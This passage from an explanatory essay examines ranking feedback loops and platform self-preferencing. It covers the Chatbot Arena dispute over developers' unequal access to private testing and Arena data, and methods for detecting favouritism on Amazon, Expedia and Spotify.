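A platform can also separate both sides of the market, so that treated users see only treated adverts or creators. At Tencent, treated adverts would then have competed only with adverts whose scores had the same kind of history. But the separation can itself change users' behaviour. Researchers at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, gave every group the same algorithm and varied only how many creators each group could see (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026, *The Price of Isolation*). Among groups with 10% of viewers, those that could see 10% of creators spent 12.3% less time on new content from unfamiliar creators than those that could see 70%. In a smaller market with 2% of each side, the loss was 29.8%. The effect on total viewing was about ten times smaller, but experiments that promote new creators are meant to measure the kind of viewing that fell most.

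Advertising budgets also link the two groups, because money spent in one is no longer available in the other. Liao, Kroer and colleagues (2024) note in *Interference Among First-Price Pacing Equilibria* that platforms often split each budget between the groups, but that very small budgets make the results less precise. They propose running such tests in several smaller parts of the market at once.

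The best design depends on how the groups affect each other. Shekhar and Howard (2026), in *Choosing Online Experiment Designs under Interference in Ads, Recommendations, and Member-Experience Systems*, compared six designs on four public datasets, to which they added artificial interference. Their method chose a different design for each of three datasets: assigning individual users, assigning groups of similar users, and switching everyone back and forth between the old and new versions. Switching would keep treated and control adverts from competing at the same moment, but at Tencent each advert's record would carry over from one period to the next unless the platform reset it.

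## Chatbot Arena and unequal access to the comparisons that rank AI models

At Tencent, the treated adverts lost places to others in the same ranking because their records were worse. AI developers also compete for places in a ranking, and some may have been better able to prepare for it. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by the votes of visitors who compare their answers. Researchers from several universities launched it in May 2023, and it was later renamed LMArena and then Arena. In April 2025, a group of researchers argued that the operator had given a few large developers far more of these comparisons than it gave others, and that this helped them climb further.

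### From votes to a rating

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor votes for one answer, for a tie or for "both are bad", and only then learns the models' names. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that the platform picks the two models for each "battle" and changes how often it picks each model as models join or leave the platform.

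Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank players from head-to-head results. It looks for the scores that best fit all the votes, under the rule

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score)/400))

Suppose A wins 60 of 100 battles against B, with no ties. The odds are 1.5 to 1, which puts A 400 × log₁₀(1.5), or about 70 points, above B. If B also wins 60 of 100 battles against C, then A is 141 points above C. The rating model predicts that A would beat C 69% of the time, although there have been no battles between them.

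This rule is only an approximation. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores predict. Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard.

Since visitors vote before they see the models' names, a high rank does not directly win votes. Extra battles don't raise a score by themselves. If A had won 600 of 1,000 battles against B, the estimated gap would still be 70 points, but with less uncertainty. By contrast, every further sale raised Naver's sales index. On Arena, exposure can feed a reinforcing loop only indirectly, for example if a developer learns something from the battles that helps its next model win.

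### Who received the data

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) alleged such a feedback loop. By their account, Chatbot Arena shows some developers' models more often and lets those developers test many private versions. The developers receive more prompts and votes, which they can use to tune later models to the same test.

Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models Arena ranks, and they began the study after noticing that Arena seldom showed one of those models. Arena sells private evaluations to the developers it ranks, according to Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns*.

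The study analyzed two million battles and covered 243 models from 42 developers. It used each developer's share of battles to estimate its share of the data. By this estimate, OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. All proprietary models received 61.4%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%.

Much of this gap comes from differences in the number of models. If the other 119 models were all proprietary, the average proprietary model received about 1.4 times as much data as an open-weight one and 2.4 times as much as an open-source one. Access is still unequal by this measure, but the gap is much smaller than in the totals for OpenAI and Google.

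The researchers also collected about 150 battles a day from January to March 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 appeared in 34 of 100 battles on the day after its release, while the small developer Reka's highest daily figure was 5 of 151. Comparing peaks favours developers with many models, since each model is another chance of a high figure, but 34 of 100 is too high to be due to chance. New models need votes quickly, so GPT-4.5's peak probably reflects its newness more than OpenAI's size.

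The researchers identified private models by asking each one who had made it. They found 27 from Meta, 10 from Google, 7 from Amazon and none from academic labs. These counts are approximate because models sometimes answer such questions wrongly. Meta was about to release Llama 4, and the version it then put on the leaderboard differed from the one people could download. Willison (2025) quotes the operator's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to please human voters.

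Companies with more private versions also get more data. When Cohere went from one version to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

### What training on Arena data achieved

Singh and colleagues tested whether training on Arena conversations improves a model's performance on Arena prompts. They trained a small Cohere model three times, for the same number of steps but with different shares of Arena conversations in the training data. An AI judge compared each version's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. The researchers also tested the versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

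| Arena conversations in the training data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

On Arena's rating scale, a rise in win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% would equal about 200 points, and the first 30% of Arena data accounts for about 150 of them. Having some of this data may therefore matter more than having the most. Arena publishes part of its conversations, so smaller developers can get some of it.

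Old conversations help with new battles partly because visitors repeat prompts. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

Singh and colleagues interpret the flat MMLU scores as a sign of overfitting, or learning the peculiarities of one test instead of improving in general. The scores are weak evidence of overfitting because a model can become better at explaining things to people without knowing more facts, and a multiple-choice test would not measure that improvement.

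The experiment also leaves two steps of the alleged loop untested. First, it does not establish that any large developer trained on its Arena data, which the paper infers from the incentive to rank highly. Second, ArenaHard uses an AI judge rather than human voters. The paper cites a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard's ranking and Arena's, but that correlation may not hold for models trained specifically on Arena conversations.

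### Publishing the best of several scores

A developer can also gain from private testing without any further training. With 3,000 votes, chance typically moves a score by about six points in either direction. Suppose a developer privately tests ten identical copies of a model whose true score is 1,200. The highest of the ten scores will average about 1,210. If the developer publishes only that score, it gains about ten points from luck.

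Ten points matter because the leaderboard is crowded. When *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) was written, the top model beat the 20th-ranked model 58% of the time. That win rate corresponds to a gap of about 56 points, or roughly three points per place.

But versions of a model usually differ, so the one that scores highest may really be better. The table gives the average gain from publishing only the best result. The last two columns assume that the versions' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a value that Singh and colleagues use as an example.

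| Versions tested | Identical versions: gain from luck | Different versions: gain from luck | Different versions: gain from a better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 points | 1 point | 11 points |
| 10 | 10 points | 3 points | 29 points |
| 27 | 13 points | 4 points | 38 points |

Points gained by luck shrink as new votes arrive. If the published score keeps the old 3,000 votes, the ten points gained from testing ten identical copies fall to five after 3,000 new votes and to one after 27,000. The gain from picking a better version remains. "Better" here means only that Arena's voters prefer it, and Meta's customised Llama 4 suggests that the version they prefer can differ from the one a developer releases to everyone else.

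Singh and colleagues tested both cases on the live site. Two identical copies of one Cohere model scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Chance could easily explain the 17-point gap between the identical copies, since each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, but the 38-point gap between the different versions is harder to explain by chance alone.

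#### Later studies of luck and selection

Later studies confirm that a narrow lead can be fragile. Hays and colleagues prove that a developer can improve its chance of first place by openly submitting copies of the same model, under conditions such as the model having a realistic but uncertain chance of winning. This works without private testing because each copy gets its own sample of votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) found that removing two of 57,477 votes put a different model first. The researchers searched for the votes that most affected the ranking, so random errors would rarely have such an effect.

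Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, studied the Open LLM Leaderboard, where every model answers the same questions. They compared each model with the one ranked just below it and found that 391 of 394 leads were too small to be statistically convincing, even assuming no hidden versions. They also calculated that testing 27 related versions would be like testing 5 to 19 independent ones, because related models tend to make the same mistakes. On Arena, each version gets its own votes, so chance errors in the scores are more independent.

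These studies are about luck and selection. They do not test whether Arena data helped a developer's next model to rise.

### The operator's reply

LMArena, which operates Chatbot Arena, disputed most of the paper in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objected to a figure of 8.8% for open-source models and put open models at 40.9%. But the paper counts open-weight models separately, and its two groups add up to 38.6%, so the two sides nearly agree on this figure.

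LMArena objected to the claim that private testing could add 100 points or more to a score, because the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated scores. This criticism is fair, and the paper's figures are also inconsistent. A summary gives about 100 points for ten versions, while the main text gives about 50 for 20. LMArena's simulation, based on real votes, found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. For 50 identical copies, the paper's formula gives an upper limit of 18 points, and the exact average is about 14. The two sides therefore largely agree on how much luck adds, and the larger figures come from real differences between versions.

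LMArena says a good benchmark should help developers find the best version of their model. I think that is right about the chosen model's score, but it doesn't answer the complaint about unequal access. A developer who can try ten versions on the actual test has an advantage over an equally good developer who tries only one.

LMArena replied that any developer may test as many versions as its capacity allows, and that it had published its policy in March 2024. But it also promised that a future policy would state explicitly that developers may test several versions, which suggests that the earlier one was unclear. As evidence of equal treatment, it said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. At least some of the Cohere models were part of the researchers' experiment, and Cohere had tested none before that experiment.

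LMArena also correctly pointed out that the training experiment used ArenaHard and an AI judge instead of Arena's human voters, and that the scores of the identical copies were within the margin of error. Singh and colleagues still repeated their main findings in slides for the NeurIPS 2025 conference.

### What changed, and the rules in 2026

The operator changed several rules in 2025. According to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, which has since been replaced, it would list retired models publicly from June and share all the votes behind the leaderboard from July. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records two further changes. Since July 2025, each battle has counted for less the more often similar battles appear. Since September 2025, models that Arena first tested anonymously have carried a "preliminary" label until they collect enough votes after release. Arena also now publishes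 a range of plausible ranks next to each model's rank.

Developers can still test several versions and keep the results private. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the policy in force in late October 2026, Arena gives the developer the results and removes the unreleased model. It also shares conversations from these tests to help developers improve their models. A developer that wants a leaderboard score before the official release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model, a rule that would have covered a case like Llama 4.

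Chatbot Arena's policy requires every battle to include at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles to be between public models only. Unreleased models can therefore supply one answer in each of the other 80% of battles, or up to 40% of all answers. The policy sets no fixed limit on how many of those answers can come from one developer's models.

Arena also found a possible new feedback loop. Since March 2026, it has turned 10% of ordinary chats, in which users talk to a single model, into battles between two randomly chosen models. It found that a model had an advantage if it came from the same organisation as the model in the earlier conversation. Without a correction, developers whose models people already used most would have gained votes from that popularity. Arena now estimates this advantage and removes it from the scores.

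### Did a high rank bring more battles?

In its reply, LMArena said it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve users' experience. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the policy dated 30 April, still included the phrase "increased sampling for new and/or leading public models". The October version describes sampling only as typically uniform, with adjustments for the leaderboard's integrity and users' experience. It is unclear whether the practice changed or only the wording.

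In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the site's operators originally proposed a sampling method that favours pairs of models whose relative strength is still uncertain. Singh and colleagues saw no evidence that the site used it.

A low-ranked model can also drop out of the comparisons, since Arena may retire a model when several developers offer cheaper and better ones. In March and April 2025, 205 of the 243 models appeared in ten battles or fewer on average, although the official list of retired models included only 47. Such low exposure affected about 88% of open models and 80% of proprietary ones.

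Arena says its weighting keeps scores unbiased however often it shows each model. Even if that is true, the weighting cannot remove what a developer has learned from the extra conversations. No study has followed a developer to see whether a high rank brings extra data and whether that data helps its next model rank higher. Nor has anyone measured how many extra battles a model gets because of its high rank, rather than because it is new or its developer has many models.

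The top-ranked model has also changed quickly. A Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and another Google model was first a day later. A feedback loop strong enough to lock in one leader would have prevented these changes, but a weaker one could still help Google and OpenAI stay ahead of smaller developers while the two companies overtake each other.

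## How to tell a feedback loop from a deserved lead

Arena has the records to test whether a high rank helps a developer's next model. Most investigators have much less data. They see one seller ahead of the others and want to know why. The platform may favour it, being ahead may have increased its lead, buyers may prefer what it sells, or all three may be true.

In the example of two equal sellers, favour is the weight w and feedback is the loop strength γ. Economists have good tests for favour, mostly developed for rules against self-preferencing. Few of these tests measure feedback, and some remove part of its effect from the result.

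### Before and after a dated change

If a platform changes its ranking on a known date, an investigator can compare ranks before and after that date. The investigator needs regular records of ranks starting before the change, and a group of sellers that the change did not target.

For *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act*, Waldfogel (2024) ran 100 common searches every week on 22 of Amazon's national sites from June 2023 to March 2024. On 6 September 2023, the European Commission designated Amazon a "gatekeeper" under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that forbids the largest platforms to favour their own products in rankings. Until the end of October, Amazon's own brands ranked about 30 places higher than other products with similar prices, star ratings, numbers of ratings and Prime status. The gap then fell abruptly to about 20 places and stayed there. Other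 common brands showed no such change, and Amazon's products are unlikely to have lost that much appeal in a few weeks.

The method is good at detecting a change in treatment, but it can't show whether the remaining gap of 20 places reflects favouritism or real appeal. Waldfogel points out that if Amazon's rankings were neutral by March 2024, as the company stated, they must have favoured its brands before. Amazon's reason for the change is also unclear, because the gap shrank outside the EU too, and the Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon in the same month as the designation.

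The data covers only the first three pages of results, so products can also drop out of it. When Waldfogel compared the same product in the same search, its rank worsened by only two places, against more than ten for Amazon's brands overall. The two-place figure excludes falls beyond the third page, such as from page two to page five.

To detect a loop, the investigator has to keep watching after the platform changes its adjustment. In the two-seller example with γ = 0.5, A's long-run odds are 1.21. If the platform stops favouring A, the odds fall to 1.10 in the next round, then to 1.05 and 1.02. An investigator who compared only the rounds just before and after the change would miss half of A's lead, measured in log odds. By following later rounds, the investigator can see the whole lead disappear and can also calculate γ, since each round's log odds are half those of the round before.

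Amazon's gap stayed flat from November to March, which could mean either that past ranks had little influence on later ones or that a feedback loop was too slow to detect in that time. The second explanation is possible because Waldfogel compared products with similar numbers of ratings, and a total built up over years changes little in four months.

A comparison between countries can stand in for a before-and-after comparison. *What's in the Box* reports that Amazon's American site often recommends alternatives on the pages of Amazon Basics products, while its Canadian site systematically suppresses these recommendations. Products that earned a recommendation in the United States but were denied one in Canada lost 11% of their sales volume. This measures how exposure affects sales. Finding a loop would also require checking whether the lost sales then lowered the products' ranks.

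Some changes affect one product at a time, such as when Amazon shows no Featured Offer for it. *Determinants and Effects of Buy Box Suppression on Amazon* (Gleason, Zhang and Wilson, 2026) tracks the effects of this suppression over time. This kind of data is needed to tell whether a loss grows or fades.

### Sellers with the same visible features

Many investigators have only one set of search results and don't know when the platform adjusted the scores. They can compare the platform's own products with others that have the same price, rating and delivery time, usually with a regression that estimates how much each feature contributes to rank. They treat any remaining advantage as a sign that the platform favours its own products.

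*Self-Preferencing at Amazon* (Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay, 2023) used a browser extension to record what 184 frequent shoppers saw in 3,019 searches. Amazon's brands ranked 6.2 places higher than other products in the same search. Among products with similar prices, reviews, delivery and relevance, the advantage was 3.8 places, about 60% of what a paid advert gained. But Amazon also knows how often people click on and buy each product, and its brands may rank higher because they do well on those measures.

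Raval (2022), in *Steering in One Click*, applied the method to the Buy Box, using offers for about 830,000 products in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and France. The statistical model correctly predicted the winner for 80% of products with several offers. In the model, a seller with a perfect record that used Fulfilment by Amazon (FBA) had a disadvantage against Amazon's own shop equivalent to a 16% higher price. If the same seller shipped its own orders, the disadvantage was equivalent to a 46% higher price. The data did not include delivery times, so part of the 46% may reflect slower delivery.

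The method does not always find that a platform favours its own products. Juergensmeier and Skiera (2023) applied it to search results on three Amazon marketplaces and found almost no evidence of self-preferencing. The method's main weakness is that the platform's products may be more or less attractive because of a feature the investigator cannot see.

Reimers and Waldfogel (2024) tested this kind of comparison in simulations in *A Framework for Detection, Measurement, and Welfare Analysis of Platform Bias*. It gave the right answer in 78% of cases overall, but in only 13% of cases where the platform was unbiased. The 13% figure mostly reflects how the simulations were set up. Only one of the seven correlations they tried between ownership and hidden appeal was zero, and the samples were large enough that any other correlation would be mistaken for bias.

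### What the controls hide

Investigators control for ratings and past sales to avoid blaming a platform for ranking good products highly. But if the platform favoured a seller last year, some of the seller's reviews and sales this year are a result of that favouritism. Comparing the seller only with others that have as many reviews hides that part of its advantage.

In the two-seller example, each round's log odds are log w plus the loop strength γ times the previous round's log odds. An investigator who holds past sales equal removes the second term, which is the loop's entire contribution, and is left with log w. With w = 1.1, the comparison gives odds of 1.1 however strong the loop is.

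| Loop strength γ | Odds with past sales held equal | A's actual long-run odds | Share of the lead detected, in logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.21 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 1.10 | 2.59 | 10% |

The comparison detects a share of 1 − γ, so it works worst where the loop is strongest. The review of Kakao's dispatch code had a similar problem because it took the acceptance rates as given.

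Leaving out the controls creates the opposite problem, since a better seller also has more sales. *Discrimination In Multi-Phase Systems*, which studies child protection, calls this error omitted variables bias and the opposite one included variables bias. Amazon's brands had an average of 20,134 ratings in the search study, against 7,644 for other products in the same searches. If they earned all of those by being good, 3.8 places is the better estimate of favour, but the full effect is larger if many came from earlier prominence. Hidden appeal could also put the true figure below 3.8, so 3.8 and 6.2 are not lower and upper limits.

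One solution is to use records from before the favour began, or features that selection can't change, such as the length of a cable. Another is to estimate γ separately and divide the detected log advantage by 1 − γ. If γ = 0.5, a detected log advantage of log 1.1 becomes log 1.21.

Raval's estimates allow a rough version of this for the Buy Box. For an FBA seller, going from 1,000 to 100,000 ratings had the same effect as a price cut of about 5%. In the model, a seller's odds of winning the Buy Box are proportional to its number of ratings raised to the power 0.092. If ratings grow in line with sales, γ through this route is about 0.09, and controlling for the number of ratings hides only about 9% of the log advantage. The loop could be stronger if Amazon also uses records that Raval could not see, such as recent sales. Still, the low estimate is some evidence that the Buy Box problem was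 mainly direct favour.

### Sales at the same rank

An *outcome test* examines how products perform after the platform has ranked them. Suppose a platform ranks books by how well it expects them to sell. Fifth-place books at the same price should sell about equally well, whoever published them. If the platform's own books in fifth place sell half as many copies as other publishers' books in that position, the platform has probably ranked its own books too high. The test requires data on ranks, prices and sales, but not a full list of what makes a book attractive.

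Reimers and Waldfogel derive this test from a definition of bias. They call a ranking unbiased if it gives the best possible result for some balance between the interests of shoppers and sellers. A platform that gives its own products extra points departs from such a ranking, so shoppers and sellers together get less than they could. In the simulations, the outcome test was right 98% of the time, and when it was wrong, it had missed a small bias.

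They then applied both methods to three real platforms.

| Platform and group | Equal visible features | Outcome test |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's books among Kindle Daily Deals | Ranked about 24% better than their features justify | Sell 50% less than other books at the same rank; ranked far too high |
| Chain hotels on Expedia | Ranked 0.7 places too low | Ranked 2.1 places too low |
| Major-label songs on Spotify's New Music Friday | Ranked 1.2 places too high | Ranked 4.2 places too low |

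The two methods lead to opposite conclusions about Spotify. The outcome test's result matches the finding by Aguiar, Waldfogel and Zeijen that Spotify's own playlists favoured independent labels, though the two studies share an author.

In the Kindle test, a fuller model showed that Amazon's books should have been in 41st place on average out of about 50, but they were in 17th or 18th. However, the sales figures are estimates based on bestseller ranks. Nearly all of Amazon's books can also be borrowed through a subscription, Kindle Unlimited, and the estimates may not count borrowing and buying in the same way. The test also assumes that a higher position helps Amazon's books and other books equally.

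An outcome test detects only some kinds of feedback loop. Suppose a platform once favoured product A and still counts the sales from that time in A's score, but shoppers can't see those sales. A then ranks higher than its appeal warrants and sells less than the products ranked near it. The test can detect this even if the platform no longer favours anyone, but it should compare old products with new ones, whoever owns them. The Chinese study in which shoppers preferred newcomers' products to those of established sellers produced similar evidence.

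But suppose the early sales brought A hundreds of reviews, which persuade shoppers to buy it. A then sells as well as its neighbours, and the test detects no problem. The test correctly shows that the ranking suits today's shoppers, but it does not show that A would have led without the earlier favour.

Haupt (2026), in *The Self Preferencing Prohibition as a Fairness Provision*, argues that outcome tests make the right comparison when researchers can estimate how products would have done under other rankings. Such a comparison accounts for consumers' revealed preferences. I think that is right for judging whether a platform favours some products now, but preferences revealed after years of unequal exposure can partly result from the feedback loop.

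### Audits with test accounts

An outsider can also run a *sock-puppet audit*, which means creating accounts or sending automated queries, changing one thing at a time and recording the platform's answers. The audit needs no cooperation from the platform, and it can cover services that have no public ranking, such as AI assistants.

*Invisible to the Machine* (2026) used such an audit to study which restaurants, cafés and bars AI systems recommend, and compared the answers with a complete census of the market. In a preliminary analysis, places listed by a third-party data provider were more likely to be recommended, with an odds ratio of 1.70. After the researchers corrected errors in matching the names in the AI's answers to real places, the same underlying data gave a ratio of 0.84, which was not statistically different from no effect.

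For example, suppose there are 1,000 listed and 1,000 unlisted restaurants, and the AI recommends 100 of each. If the matching software misses 40 of the recommended unlisted restaurants, the researcher counts only 60. The measured odds of being recommended are then 100 to 900 for listed restaurants and 60 to 940 for unlisted ones, an odds ratio of 1.74, although the AI recommended both groups at the same rate.

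Platforms personalise results, so test accounts can also see results that ordinary users do not. The browser extension in the Amazon study avoided this problem by recording real people's searches, but researchers could not use it to vary one factor at a time. An audit also needs to cover enough of the platform. *Investigating Nudges toward Related Sellers on E-commerce Marketplaces* (2024) identifies three places where Amazon can steer a shopper between sellers: the Buy Box, the list of other offers and the way it presents sellers' performance.

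#### Repeating the audit with the new records

A standard audit compares sellers or applicants with equal records, so, like the controls, it misses any earlier bias that shaped those records. In *Systemic Discrimination*, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2025) developed an *iterated audit* for this problem, in which the results of one round determine the records that applicants bring to the next. In one field experiment, they show how racial discrimination can accumulate over several rounds of hiring.

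The same idea would work for a ranking. If γ = 0.5, an auditor who gives A and B equal records measures odds of 1.10. The auditor then gives A the slightly better record that those odds would have produced, and measures 1.15. Two more rounds give 1.18 and 1.20, approaching the limit of 1.21. If the rule stays the same, the first two rounds are enough to estimate γ, because the log odds grow by a fraction γ between them, which is half in this example.

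This would be hard for someone outside the marketplace, because building a sales record requires real sales and inventing one would be fraud. The platform could do it easily by running altered records through a copy of its ranking system.

### Random ranks and temporary boosts

Random assignment removes most doubts about hidden quality, as it did with the Kickstarter gifts. The travel site Expedia released data on 399,342 hotel searches from 2013. For 121,545 of those searches, it showed the hotels in random order.

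Reimers and Waldfogel used these data to estimate how much of a high-ranking hotel's advantage came from its position. Among hotels with the same price, stars and other visible features, the odds of being chosen fell by about 12% with each place down the ordinary list and by about 8% with each place down the random lists. On a log scale, position therefore accounted for about 60% of the drop in the ordinary list, and the rest came from appeal that the visible features did not capture. These figures apply to searches that ended in a booking.

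Outsiders can randomise too, at least on volunteers' screens. *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice* (Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay, 2025) used a browser extension to hide Amazon's brands from some shoppers, random products from others and nothing from a control group. Shoppers who couldn't see Amazon's brands chose products with similar prices, star ratings and delivery, but far fewer reviews. They did not search more or spend more time at other shops.

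Farronato and colleagues use these choices to model demand and estimate that removing Amazon's brands would reduce shoppers' benefit by 5.4%. Moving the brands down to places that match their visible features would also reduce it slightly, because a substantial group of shoppers likes them. (One of the researchers joined Amazon in August 2025, after the team had completed the analysis.) These estimates are good evidence that part of the brands' high rank suits shoppers today. They are little help in identifying a loop, since some of that liking may come from years of prominence. The experiment also could not show whether lost sales lead to lower ranks, because hiding products from volunteers hardly affects Amazon's own records.

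#### Following a boost after it ends

The most direct test for a loop is to raise randomly chosen items for a while, stop, and then follow their ranks and sales. Only the platform can run this test. The sleep-reminder experiment worked this way, with users assigned at random, and its effects lasted several weeks.

Detecting the lead left by a small boost takes a lot of data. If γ is 0.5 and a 10% boost has run long enough for A's odds to reach 1.21, the odds are 1.05 in the second round after the boost ends. To have an 80% chance of detecting that lead, the platform needs about 14,000 combined sales by A and B in that round. If the boost doubles A's odds in every round, the odds in the second round after it ends are 1.41, and about 270 sales are enough. But with such a large boost, the platform shows more people things they don't want, and γ may be different for large leads.

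Interference can also make the gap look too large. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which this error was as large as the effect. Their same-method check can show when an experiment has altered the groups' records.

A lasting gain can also come from practice. A new seller who gets 200 extra orders may learn to pack parcels properly, and then deserves the better rank. The platform could separate the effect of practice from the feedback loop by leaving the extra sales out of the score for a random half of the boosted sellers. Both halves would get the same practice and the same reviews, so a later difference between them would have to come from counting the extra sales in the score.

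### Separating recommendations from taste in old records

Sometimes the only data available is a table of past ratings. In *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017) try to separate the ratings people would have given anyway from those caused by recommendations. They acknowledge that this is impossible without strong assumptions. Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt later proved a similar limit for sales histories.

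They assume that the system recommends items similar to those a user already rated, and that each round of recommendations adds a smaller layer than the one before. The layers add up in the same kind of series as in the two-seller example. The method first breaks the table into patterns, such as a group of dramas that the same people tend to like. If a pattern's true strength is s, then

observed strength = s / (1 − αs²)

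where α reflects how often users accept recommendations. The researcher knows the observed strength, chooses α and solves for s. With α = 1, an observed strength of 2 implies a true strength of 0.78, and an observed strength of 0.5 implies 0.41. The method therefore removes 61% of the strong pattern but only 17% of the weak one.

Comparing the original and corrected ratings then gives each dataset a score, roughly the share of ratings that the recommender appears to have influenced.

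| Dataset | Known feedback | Share apparently influenced |
|---|---|---|
| Jester (jokes, two datasets) | No recommender | 4% and 5% |
| Music Lab without download counts | None visible to listeners | 11% |
| Music Lab with download counts | Popularity of each song | 15% |
| Netflix | Recommender | 27% |
| MovieLens (films, three datasets) | Recommender | 28% to 38% |

The method ranks datasets correctly where the right order is known, which is impressive given that it uses only one table. But it attributes 11% of Music Lab ratings to feedback even when listeners saw no counts, so a score of 15% on an unknown platform would be weak evidence of feedback. Sinha and colleagues think the MovieLens scores rise with the size of the dataset because recommendations had more time to accumulate. The larger datasets also contain many more films and users, which might affect the score even without feedback.

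The method also attributes part of a strong pattern to the recommender, so if thousands of people really do like the same films, it will remove some of that agreement. And it assumes that each new layer is smaller than the last, which rules out runaway loops.

Records of what the system recommended are much more useful than ratings alone. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) treats random recommendations as free of the loop, because what a user sees then does not depend on earlier ratings. It argues that a system can avoid the loop without choosing at random if it estimates what a recommendation causes a user to do, instead of learning directly from the ratings it collected. Even a small share of random recommendations in the log gives an investigator some exposures that the loop did not determine.

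### A sequence of checks

An investigator without the platform's data can do the following:

1. Find out which records the score uses and whether the platform collects them in the same way for every group.
2. List known rule changes with their dates, and start recording ranks before the next one. Real users' screens are better than test accounts for this, and someone should check by hand a sample of the matched names.
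3. Estimate the favoured group's advantage twice, with and without controls that the loop could have changed, and publish both results. If early review counts are available from archived pages, use those as well.
4. Follow the lead for months after a change. A lead that continues to shrink after favour ends suggests a loop with γ below 1, but a constant lead could mean either real appeal or a slow loop.
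5. If sales estimates exist, compare sales at the same rank, both between the platform's products and others and between old products and new ones.

These checks can provide good evidence of favour. They will rarely measure the loop, and stronger evidence requires the platform's cooperation or a regulator's power to demand data. In the EU, the Digital Services Act also gives approved researchers a way to request data from very large platforms. With access, the investigator can continue:

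6. Get the full history of ranking changes, along with views, clicks and sales for each item. Repeat the comparison at the same rank with real sales figures.
7. Rank a sample of old searches again without the disputed rule, as Naver did in its simulation. This gives the direct effect.
8. Replace the favoured sellers' records with the ones they would probably have had without the rule, and rank the searches again. The additional change in rank is an estimate of what the loop contributed.
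9. Boost a random group of items for a limited time and follow them after the boost ends. Check for interference, and leave the extra sales out of the score for half of the group.

The eighth check depends on a guess about what sellers would have sold, so the ninth should come before any large penalty or correction. If the boosted items soon return to their old places, and the leader sells as well as its neighbours do at the same rank, the platform has little reason to push the leader down.

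## Ways to weaken a loop and what they cost

If a lead comes from a loop, the platform can show lesser-known sellers more often, interpret its records differently, or change how it turns those records into a score. These remedies mostly affect the loop strength γ, while rules against favouring particular sellers affect the constant advantage w.

### Giving uncertain sellers some exposure

*Exploration* changes the selection step. The platform shows some sellers it knows little about, accepts that some will disappoint, and uses the results to correct their scores.

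In the example of two equal sellers, suppose the platform picks A or B at random in a share ε of cases and follows the scores in the rest. Near an even split, this lowers the loop strength from γ to (1 − ε) × γ. With γ = 1.2, the loop strength falls below 1 once the platform picks at random in more than a sixth of cases.

| Selections at random (γ = 1.2) | A's long-run share at w = 1.1 | A's long-run share after w returns to 1 |
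|---|---|---|
| None | approaches 100% | approaches 100% |
| 10% | 88% | 85% |
| 20% | 71% | 50% |

A little exploration therefore limits the lead but doesn't end it. Buyers lose nothing here because the sellers are equally good, but a real platform can't assume that.

In *Addressing Cold Start in Product Search via Empirical Bayes*, Han, Castells and colleagues (2022) at Amazon measured the downside in a shop's search engine. They tested two versions of a method that predicts how well a new product will do, ranks it on that prediction, and corrects the prediction as results arrive.

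| Change compared with ordinary search | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Views of new products | +97% | +14% |
| Purchases of new products | +39% | +11% |
| All purchases | −0.5% | +0.08% (not significant) |

Assuming that the views new products already had kept producing sales at the same rate, the extra views produced sales at about 40% of that rate in the first version and 82% in the second. The second version made better predictions and updated them every two hours instead of once a day. It also stopped promoting a new product when its results were clearly below those of established ones. For example, if established products get clicks on 5% of views, the rule stops promoting a new product that has at most one click after 100 views. A product exactly as good as the established ones has about a 4% chance of getting so few clicks, so reducing the sales lost to exploration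 brings back a little of the original problem.

*BayesCNS*, a similar method in another large search system, raised interactions with new items by 10.6% and overall success by about 1%. The gains from exploration can evidently outweigh its losses, at least when the predictions are good.

Ordinary A/B tests tend to understate the value of exploration because, as in the example of the cleaning companies, the control group benefits from the other group's trials. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, avoided this on one of the largest short-video platforms by dividing the videos as well as the users. For one group of users, the app reserved places for new and little-watched videos. A video stopped qualifying for these places once it had enough positive responses, and only responses after that point counted towards the result.

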